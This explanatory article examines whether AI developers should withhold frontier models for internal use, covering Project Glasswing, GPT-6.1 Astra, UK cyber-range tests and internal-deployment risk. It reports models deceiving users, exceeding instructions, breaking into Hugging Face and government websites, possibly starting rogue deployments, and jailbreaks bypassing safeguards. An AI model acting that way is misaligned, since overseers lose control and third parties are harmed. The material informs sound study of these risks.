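# Withholding frontier AI models for internal use: safety precaution or private advantage

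## What does it mean to withhold a frontier model, and which models have been withheld?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Companies that build these models usually sell access to them through an app or through a programming interface that lets other software call the model. Occasionally a company withholds a finished model, which means keeping it off the market while its own employees, and sometimes a few chosen partners, use it. The company usually gives safety as the reason, since a model that can find flaws in software is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Critics reply that the company meanwhile keeps the model's commercial, scientific and political benefits, and that nobody outside agreed to the arrangement.

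On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that staff at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, were debating whether withholding their best models should become normal. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale and that neither has managed to make them safe enough to release.

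Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are weighing three options. The companies could reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, meaning use only within the organisation that developed them. They could keep the models internal but sell narrower products built on them for business, science or mathematics. Or they could stop training more powerful models altogether. Under the first two options, the developer would still have a model that the public could not use. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*, noted that neither company had announced an end to public releases.

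An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and extends to how it uses its own models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

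The report is good evidence that the debate is happening, but much weaker evidence of how many employees hold the bleakest view or how far ahead the internal models are. Its sources are anonymous, and some work at neither company. Readers cannot tell how many work at each, how senior they are, or whether they have used the models in question. The report gives no number for "many employees". Its headline describes models too powerful "to ever release", but in the text some insiders think the problem is fixable. Other parts are easier to check. Very capable unreleased models certainly exist, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI has published hundreds of mathematical results from a model it has not released.

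### Degrees of access

Several arrangements lie between a model that only its developer can use and one that anyone can download, and most of the disputed cases involve one of them.

The most restricted form of access is internal use only. Even then, a company may let a small team test a model before the rest of the staff can use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a 24-hour review held before an early version was opened to widespread internal use. This was the company's first such review, and it was meant to check that the model would not damage internal systems. OpenAI's safety overview for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, likewise lists an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not intend.

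The next option is limited release, in which only selected outside organisations get access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). These partners had to use it for cybersecurity, under a defensive programme named Project Glasswing. The company later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. A limited-release model can also be sold commercially. Anthropic's page for the current version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, lists prices for vetted customers of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a token being a short piece of text. Outside testers, including government bodies, often get access to a model too, but only to evaluate it.

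A company can also release a model to the public with some of its abilities blocked. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, an update of Mythos Preview, but with different safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. When a Fable 5 user sends a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model that can't complete the dangerous part. It does the same with some requests that look like attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Fable's outputs to copy some of its abilities. Vetted users can use Mythos 5 with some of these safeguards lifted. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, said the company had set the filters conservatively at launch, so some legitimate scientific and security work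 would also go to the weaker model.

Full public release means that anyone who accepts the terms and pays gets the same abilities as any other customer. It is hard to distinguish from the previous arrangement because every commercial model refuses some requests. A workable test is whether the developer keeps a less restricted version for customers it has picked. By that test, full public release has become uncommon at Anthropic. Security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which rank below the Mythos class, so ordinary buyers don't get the full abilities of those models either.

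Open weights are at the far end. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines without the developer's permission or knowledge. This is the only form of release that a company cannot reverse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave that as a reason for postponing an open model in 2025. AINews quoted him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

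One model can occupy several positions on this scale at once. The same model is in public release as Fable 5, with some abilities blocked, and in limited release as Mythos 5. Developers also make versions that outsiders never see. During training, Anthropic produces what it calls a "helpful only" version, without any safeguards, which it uses in some of its risk tests. So a public release does not give outsiders the same access as staff, because the company may have other versions of the model.

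### Routine testing and withholding

A company having a model that the public lacks is not in itself a sign of anything unusual, because every model spends some time inside the company. Developers save and test snapshots during training, then train the model further to behave as an assistant, build safeguards and bring in outside testers. It would be reckless to skip all of this work. Before releasing Fable 5, for example, Anthropic ran internal safety evaluations and had both its own staff and outsiders attack the model to find failures.

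Withholding starts when a company has finished a model and keeps using it internally without releasing it. Because the developer decides when a model counts as finished, two observable facts help: whether a release is scheduled, and whether staff are studying how the model behaves or using it for their other work.

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra but did not withhold it, because it intended to release the model all along and restricted its own use in the meantime. If such a delay counted as withholding, the term would cover nearly every model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a threshold in the company's own risk scheme. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A spokesperson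 later told Fortune (2026) that the release had slipped by some weeks. Part of the delay came from extra safety work, and part from a general pause after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, initially reserving its strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

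Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" is a harder case. The company disclosed it in a risk report on 14 August 2026, a week after OpenAI's announcement. Model 2 was apparently more powerful than Anthropic's best Mythos model, and the company had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the company's explanation that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. By that explanation, Model 2 is a by-product of research, but Anthropic also reported that its staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, for agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out on its own) and for generating data.

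If employees rely on a model every day for ordinary work, it is finished enough to count as withheld from people who can't use it, whatever its developer calls it. Model 2 was therefore withheld, though Anthropic's explanation to Axios concerned its research process rather than danger. As for what the public missed, Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

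### Open and undisclosed withholding

Outsiders can discuss Model 2 because Anthropic wrote about it. They can discuss Mythos Preview in far more detail because Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages, which it had not done before for a model it was keeping from general sale. When a company withholds a model openly, outsiders can at least ask why and compare the answer with the published tests.

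OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is an example of the other kind. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which became OpenAI's best public model. Fortune reported at the start of September that an unreleased model, which OpenAI had not publicly named, also played a key role. According to Faisal, OpenAI later described this model as an internal-only research prototype and said that it had been deactivated. The public learned of the model because it had helped to break into another company, and nothing suggests that OpenAI would have announced it otherwise.

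A developer can withhold a model secretly at first and openly later. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview, the best-documented case of open withholding, for six weeks before the company announced it. Because developers may not disclose the models they withhold, any list of cases can include only those that a developer chose to describe or that came to light through an accident, a leak or a striking result.

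### The internal–public gap

The internal–public gap is the difference, in time or capability, between the best model a company uses and the best one the public can use. Measured in time, it runs from the day staff start using a model to the day the public gets something comparable. Mythos Preview is a good example because Anthropic published the date its staff started using it, which companies rarely do.

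Anthropic began using an early version of the model internally on 24 February 2026. It announced the model on 7 April and gave it to its partners. Fable 5, the first model of the same class that anyone could buy, followed on 9 June.

| Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February: staff begin using an early version | 7 April: announcement and limited release | 42 days |
| 7 April: announcement and limited release | 9 June: Fable 5 goes on sale | 63 days |
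| 24 February: staff begin using an early version | 9 June: Fable 5 goes on sale | 105 days |
| 24 February: staff begin using an early version | Mythos-class cyber abilities for anyone, without vetting | Still open in December 2026 |

Each figure is correct for a different group of users. A company in Project Glasswing waited 42 days, and an ordinary programmer waited 105. A security researcher who has not passed Anthropic's vetting is still waiting after more than nine months, because Fable 5 and its successors block or limit the abilities that such a person would want. Anyone who quotes a single number for the gap has chosen, perhaps without noticing, who counts as the public and which abilities matter.

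The 105 days also depend on treating 9 June as the end, and that is open to question. After the launch, US export controls, which let the government restrict who may receive a technology, interrupted access to Fable 5. Suppose that customers had the model for *a* days before the interruption and then lost it for *b* days. There are three defensible ways to count:

- Up to the first day on which anyone could buy the model, the gap is 105 days.
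- Counting every day on which staff had a model of this class and the public did not, it is 105 + *b*.
- Up to the day on which the public got access that lasted, it is 105 + *a* + *b*.

With made-up values of ten days of access and twenty days of interruption, the results would be 105, 125 and 135 days. Someone judging Anthropic's conduct should leave out *b*, because the government imposed those days, but someone measuring how long outsiders went without the technology should include them.

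Whether a model is withheld can differ between countries as well. Mythos 5 also became unavailable, and when Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls, it restored access for "a set of US organizations". Partners elsewhere may have lost access for longer.

The 105-day lag is imprecise at both ends. Anthropic's staff received an early version in February, so counting from the final version would give a shorter lag. Fable 5, which the public got in June, is based on the updated Mythos 5 and so was newer than the model staff had been using in February. The 105 days are therefore the lag for a class of model, not for one set of weights.

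No rival seems to have closed the gap first by selling the public a model as capable as Mythos Preview. At the launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 outscored the competing models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark. But Fable 5 is the newer model, so a rival may still have matched Mythos Preview before then.

The definition covers capability as well as time, so a lag of 105 days means little without some idea of how much better the internal model is. On 1 September 2026, Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Astra had performed significantly better in OpenAI's tests than GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most advanced public model. That large gap mostly closed two days later, when Astra went on sale. Model 2, by contrast, had a modest lead with no set end date.

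For Astra, the gap between internal use and release can't be worked out properly without the date on which OpenAI's staff began using the model. OpenAI had a working model by 7 August, when it disclosed its test results, and released it 27 days later, but the gap might be much longer.

### Three cases

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. The company published a small version with roughly 120 million parameters but held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, shared the model with a few research groups studying its risks, and published the full model's weights on 5 November. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

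Some researchers at the time thought OpenAI's caution was a publicity stunt. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University released a full-size copy of the model that they had built themselves, more than two months before OpenAI published the original.

OpenAI's researchers continued to work with GPT-2 during their nine months of exclusive access, but mainly to study it. The model wrote plausible paragraphs but became incoherent after a page, so it could do little of the company's work and gave OpenAI no great advantage. OpenAI eventually let anyone download GPT-2's weights, which Anthropic has not done with any Mythos model.

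Anthropic's stated reason for holding back Mythos Preview was again misuse, meaning people using a model for attacks, fraud or weapons. In tests, the model had, without human help, found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic reasoned that giving everyone this ability would speed up attacks, so it chose to give defenders a head start.

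Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about what it must do as its models become more dangerous. The model's own conduct was not the main worry either. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but warned that the model's rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because it was so capable.

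Anthropic's staff continued to use Mythos Preview, and they were not limited to cybersecurity as the partners were. The company wrote that it would keep monitoring what the model contributed to its internal AI research and development. The danger Anthropic described, that attackers might get hold of the model, is a reason to keep it from strangers, but it does not explain why a trusted partner could use the model to secure software but not to design a chip or run a laboratory, while Anthropic could use it to build its next model. There may be good practical reasons for the difference, such as the work of vetting and monitoring each new use, but the system card's account of the release decision does not give them.

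The third case is GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had meant to release it in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story, that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that, according to Jain, the model showed what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back for instructions. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

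A week before the decision, OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, entered government websites without authorisation.

Accounts differ on how final the decision was. Beaumont (2026) called it a delay in the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, while Ray wrote that OpenAI would not release the model at all. OpenAI's stated concern with GPT-6.1 Astra was what the model itself would do, whereas with GPT-2 and Mythos Preview the developers feared what other people would do with the model. A model that deceives customers or exceeds its instructions can also do so when the company's own engineers use it.

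Jain seemed to accept this, saying that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company and in users' hands. But it is not known whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after September. If they stopped, OpenAI cancelled a product that had failed its tests, and the model should not be counted as withheld.

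## Does keeping a model from the public prevent misuse?

Keeping a model from the public can delay misuse, and the argument for doing so depends on what defenders accomplish in that time. Anthropic made this argument most fully when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

Attackers and defenders can both use a model that finds software flaws, but defenders need more time to act on what they find. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to confirm that the flaw is real, tell whoever maintains the code, wait for a repair that doesn't break anything else, and get that repair onto every machine that runs the software. If everyone receives the model on the same day, attackers have the advantage until the repairs are installed. Giving defenders the model first lets them finish some of the repairs before the attacks begin.

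The argument for withholding also relies on the fact that a company can end a delay at any time but can't fully undo a release. If it releases a model too early, it can cut off its customers, but it can't recover data that attackers have stolen or take back abilities that a rival has copied by distillation. If it has released the weights, it can't even cut off access. It is therefore reasonable to wait in doubtful cases.

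All this assumes that defenders get the model and fix the flaws it finds, and that attackers don't get an equally good one elsewhere in the meantime.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and because less careful developers would soon have similar models. Its launch text, *Project Glasswing* (2026), therefore treated the restriction as a stopgap. Anthropic did not plan to sell Mythos Preview to everyone, but it hoped to sell models of the same class once it had filters that could block their most dangerous outputs.

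The programme began with eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. If spent only on output, $100 million would buy 800 billion tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash, with $2.5 million going to two open-source security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source code, and the credits don't pay them for their time.

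Before the launch, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities. Anthropic described three cases that maintainers had already fixed: a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, and a group of flaws in the Linux kernel. Automated tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

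It is much less clear how many of those flaws have been fixed. Anthropic gave no total for repairs in June, and said that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching what the model had found. When its researchers looked back on the programme in late September, they again cited the number of flaws found, 10,000. An attacker can still find a flaw that hasn't been repaired, so that number mostly measures how much work the defenders had been given.

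Indirect evidence suggests that repairs sped up. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, and that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in one update. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), credited AI with the speed. Glasswing probably contributed, since the Linux Foundation and several of those companies were partners, but by autumn many other models could do similar work.

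Publishing a fix also carries a risk, because attackers can study it before users install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that a freely downloadable model could exploit this interval, known as the patch gap, in six recent releases of the Firefox browser. A fix protects users only once it is installed, which may be long after the maintainers write it.

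Many of the roughly 150 organisations that joined in June came from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if that number is only 200,000, the programme's 200 or so organisations were one in a thousand. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into a permanent scheme with three tiers of vetted access, so the emergency measure has become an ordinary way to sell the models.

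### The UK AI Security Institute's network tests

Anthropic based its account of the danger on its own testing. The best outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through without human help. One of its earlier ranges, The Last Ones, was a small, weakly defended company network where the designers had planted a way in. The institute estimated that the range would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

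The institute then built harder ranges, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Staff spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. They followed many standard defensive practices and did not deliberately leave a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into the network in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

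| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed in twelve straight runs only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably higher than 78%. The institute also reported seeing original security research on its ranges for the first time, with both Astra models forming hypotheses and building their own tools.

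Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes limits on how far the result applies to other networks. Zero Energy had automated controls but no security team monitoring and responding, so the test didn't show whether the models could have avoided detection. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. However, the models had no passwords or internet connection, and the institute thinks they are probably more capable than the test showed.

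The testers also switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards. This was the right choice for judging the danger of misuse, because an attacker with a stolen or downloadable copy of such a model could remove the safeguards too. But the test provides little evidence about what a paying customer can do with Astra.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and the institute's results support that rating. OpenAI still sold both Astra models, with filters, and reserved the fullest cyber abilities for approved users. The tests are therefore strong evidence that the ability is dangerous, but they don't show whether withholding a model is the right response.

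### How long the head start lasts

A developer that withholds a model doesn't control how long defenders stay ahead, because their lead ends when someone else offers attackers the same ability.

A rival company may build an equally good closed model, as happened almost at once with Mythos Preview. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another April model, became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. But a rival that keeps its weights private can still filter requests and ban users, so attackers don't automatically gain from its success.

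The release of an open-weight model is the more serious event, because attackers can remove its safeguards. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. GPT-5.4 from March scored 157, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview from April scored 162 and 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171. They caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

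Epoch counted back from October, but Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, so attackers who were waiting for an open model as good as GPT-5.4 waited about five months. Over the summer, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares release dates, had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

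Whether these months are enough depends on how long repairs take. Nobody has published the real repair time, so suppose for illustration that defenders start with 10,000 known flaws and repair them at a steady rate over nine months. If attackers get the same ability after six months, 3,333 flaws will still be open, compared with 2,222 if they get it after seven.

Counting open flaws understates how much the head start helps, because the remaining flaws also stay open for less time. A better measure is the flaw-month, which is one flaw open to capable attackers for one month. If everyone gets the model on the first day, the number of open flaws falls from 10,000 to zero over nine months, averaging 5,000, for a total of 45,000 flaw-months. With a six-month head start, attackers have an average of 1,667 open flaws for three months, or 5,000 flaw-months. In general, if repairs take *R* months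 and the head start is *H* months, the share of the exposure that remains is ((*R* − *H*)/*R*)².

| Head start | Flaws open when it ends | Months until the last repair | Exposure left, compared with no head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 9 | 100% |
| 4 months | 5,556 | 5 | 31% |
| 5 months | 4,444 | 4 | 20% |
| 6 months | 3,333 | 3 | 11% |
| 7 months | 2,222 | 2 | 5% |

So a head start that is too short to finish the job can still prevent most of the harm. This is the best argument for withholding, and it holds even at the low end of the institute's range.

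However, assuming a steady rate of repair is optimistic. Maintainers tend to do the easy repairs first, and some machines in hospitals and factories never receive updates. A longer head start does not help with flaws that nobody repairs. Each defender's head start also begins only when that defender gets access. The first Glasswing partners had between four and five months before GLM-5.3 came out, while those who joined in June had two or three. On a nine-month schedule, the June group would have finished between a fifth and a third of its repairs. Anyone outside the programme had no head start, though they benefited when a partner repaired software they used.

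It is debatable whether GLM-5.3 ended the lead over attackers. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) thought it had. They wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparable models had arrived less than four months after Anthropic predicted that many rivals would have them within six to twelve months. Epoch's index still puts GLM-5.3 a little below Mythos Preview. The two assessments may differ because GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but much lower at turning them into working attacks (54.4% to 78.0%). By the second measure, which matters more to an attacker, some of the lead remained.

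The best open model in June was GLM-5.2, which the UK institute found comparable to closed models from the previous November and February, so Mythos Preview was still well ahead of anything an attacker could download. Some commentators had already dismissed the restriction by then. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had closed the gap. This was premature, though the argument was much stronger by the autumn.

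Withholding models would not have stopped most of the attacks that officials have seen so far. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC had noticed the increase since September and linked it to hacking software combined with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the agency thought that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the incidents. Earlier in November, officials had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. This could mean that defenders had used their head start well, or that attackers had not needed the new flaws yet.

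Frontier models have since improved. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind them, one that can do what GPT-6 Astra did on Zero Energy will appear around March or April 2027. The UK institute has warned that past lags don't predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps of 2026, so such a model could take longer to appear.

### Biological risk

The head-start argument is much weaker for biology. Maintainers can repair a software flaw, and the model that found it can often help write the fix. The defences against a new disease are vaccines, drugs, surveillance and checks by the companies that make DNA to order, and most of these take years to put in place. Six months would let software maintainers fix two-thirds of the flaws in the example above, but would leave people almost as exposed to a new pathogen as before.

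Refusals probably work better in biology than in cybersecurity. A request to find the flaws in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief, and many people make such requests for a living. The questions that would help most with a biological weapon are fewer, and fewer people have a good reason to ask them. A developer can therefore block them while affecting fewer customers, although the filter will also block some questions from researchers who work on vaccines or dangerous pathogens. Someone who gets past the filter still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

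Both differences favour permanently blocking a narrow set of answers, with exceptions for vetted scientists, over withholding the whole model for a few months. If no repair is coming, waiting will not make unfiltered access safe. There is also less reason to deny everyone the rest of the model if refusals do little harm to legitimate users.

Open-weight models also undermine this approach. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI, which found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful uses) in the tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American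 models did. Unless developers of open models hold back as well, a single company that withholds a model over biological risk therefore delays access to similar capabilities by only a few months, which gives defenders little time to prepare.

A model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon is also harder to measure than its ability to hack. The UK institute can let a model attack a simulated company and see whether it gets in. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment with a pathogen, so evaluators rely on questions and partial tasks, whose results are more open to interpretation.

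### Release with safeguards

Instead of withholding a model, a developer can release it with filters that block its dangerous abilities, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Most customers have no use for advanced hacking or pathogen research, so they still get nearly all the model's benefits. But attackers can then look for a way past the filters.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for models with Mythos-level cyber abilities to go on general sale. Yet Fable 5 went on sale a week later. Most likely, Anthropic had wanted filters that were both strong and precise, and settled for strong ones. A filter that blocks too much can be secure long before it is accurate, if the company accepts complaints from the legitimate users it turns away.

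The companies' own tests suggest that filters help a great deal but still let some harmful requests through. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. An attacker who is refused can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts would be 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can notice a customer who keeps trying. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers high-risk. Resold access makes this harder because it hides who the customer is.

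Fasano and colleagues bypassed the safeguards on GLM-5.3 with simple methods between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same methods failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The comparison comes from a competitor of Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but it fits what others have found about open weights. As a precaution, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, before letting anyone download them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

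The filters also hinder legitimate users. A security team whose request triggers a filter gets an answer from a weaker model, and may not be able to tell what the stronger one would have found. To avoid this, the team has to apply for vetted access, which takes time and favours organisations that can document who they are and what they do. A lone maintainer of a widely used open-source library may need the model as much as a bank does but have much less documentation to submit.

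Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* makes a similar objection to outright withholding. Defenders could not use Mythos, while attackers had a nearly comparable open model that nobody could take away. Filters with vetted exceptions answer part of this complaint, because far more defenders can qualify for access than could join Glasswing. Those who don't qualify can now use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in their software without an identity check, but attackers can use it to look for flaws in the same software.

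## Is a model safe if only its developer uses it?

Withholding a model from the public keeps it from most attackers for a while, but does nothing about harm that begins inside the company. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, described this problem in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. At the time, many companies' safety policies centred on tests before a public release, which METR compared with crash tests for cars. Crash tests make sense because an unsafe car mainly endangers the people who buy it, but a powerful model can harm people who never use it, even before anyone outside the company has heard of it.

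Thieves could steal the weights of a model that only its developer uses. Employees could misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. The model could also act on aims its developers never intended, for example by sabotaging their research or copying itself to outside computers. Testing a model just before its release comes too late to prevent any of this if staff have already been using it for weeks. Theft remains a risk for as long as the weights exist, even if the company switches off public access and stops its own staff from using the model.

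By the end of 2026 the leading companies accepted much of this. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills in November that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its scheme for handling severe risks, had required safeguards during the development of any model with "Critical" abilities, whether or not the company planned to release it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. People still disagree about how large these risks are and whether delaying a release makes them worse.

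### Looser controls and wider access

A model offered to customers has several layers of protection: standing instructions on how to behave, filters that block some requests, and software that reviews risky actions. Developers sometimes remove these layers for internal tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had not applied them in the July 2026 tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Its researchers later built a test for this behaviour and found that the public ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce attacks on computer infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

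So the same model can be much safer per task when customers use it than when the laboratory does. But the total number of incidents also depends on the number of tasks. If customers had a hundredth of the laboratory's incident rate but ran a hundred times as many tasks of this kind, they would have as many incidents as the laboratory.

Staff also connect internal models to systems that a customer's copy can't reach, such as the company's own code and computing clusters. As Mythos Preview proved reliable, Anthropic's staff often gave it wider permissions than earlier models and checked on it less. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model but probably also posed the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, whose clients can be in more danger than a novice guide's because the skilled guide is hired for harder climbs.

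Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, object that climbers choose their mountain, whereas the public is more like passengers on a plane. Their objection is strongest for internal use, because the people at risk may not know the model exists.

An internal model may also help build its successor. Mythos Preview learned partly from data that other models had generated. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised records of Mythos Preview's training and rated how worrying the new model's behaviour was. Researchers reviewed the summaries. If the older model had a flaw, it could have passed the flaw on or failed to report it.

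METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI companies' internal models could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, an outside evaluator, examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR concluded that the models could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but not one that would have held out well against security measures. It expected such deployments to become substantially better at withstanding those measures within months.

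Any of the four companies could have withdrawn from the exercise without the public knowing. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were weakly supported and of little relevance. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced such decisions.

### What the 24-hour review missed

Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview in February 2026 was an attempt to test a model before staff used it widely, as METR had asked for a year earlier. For 24 hours, only a small group could use the first version that was ready for work. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests from internal coding work, tried to get the model to steal its own weights, and looked for signs that it was hiding abilities. They found no evidence of coherent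 misaligned goals, and research leaders then opened the model to more staff.

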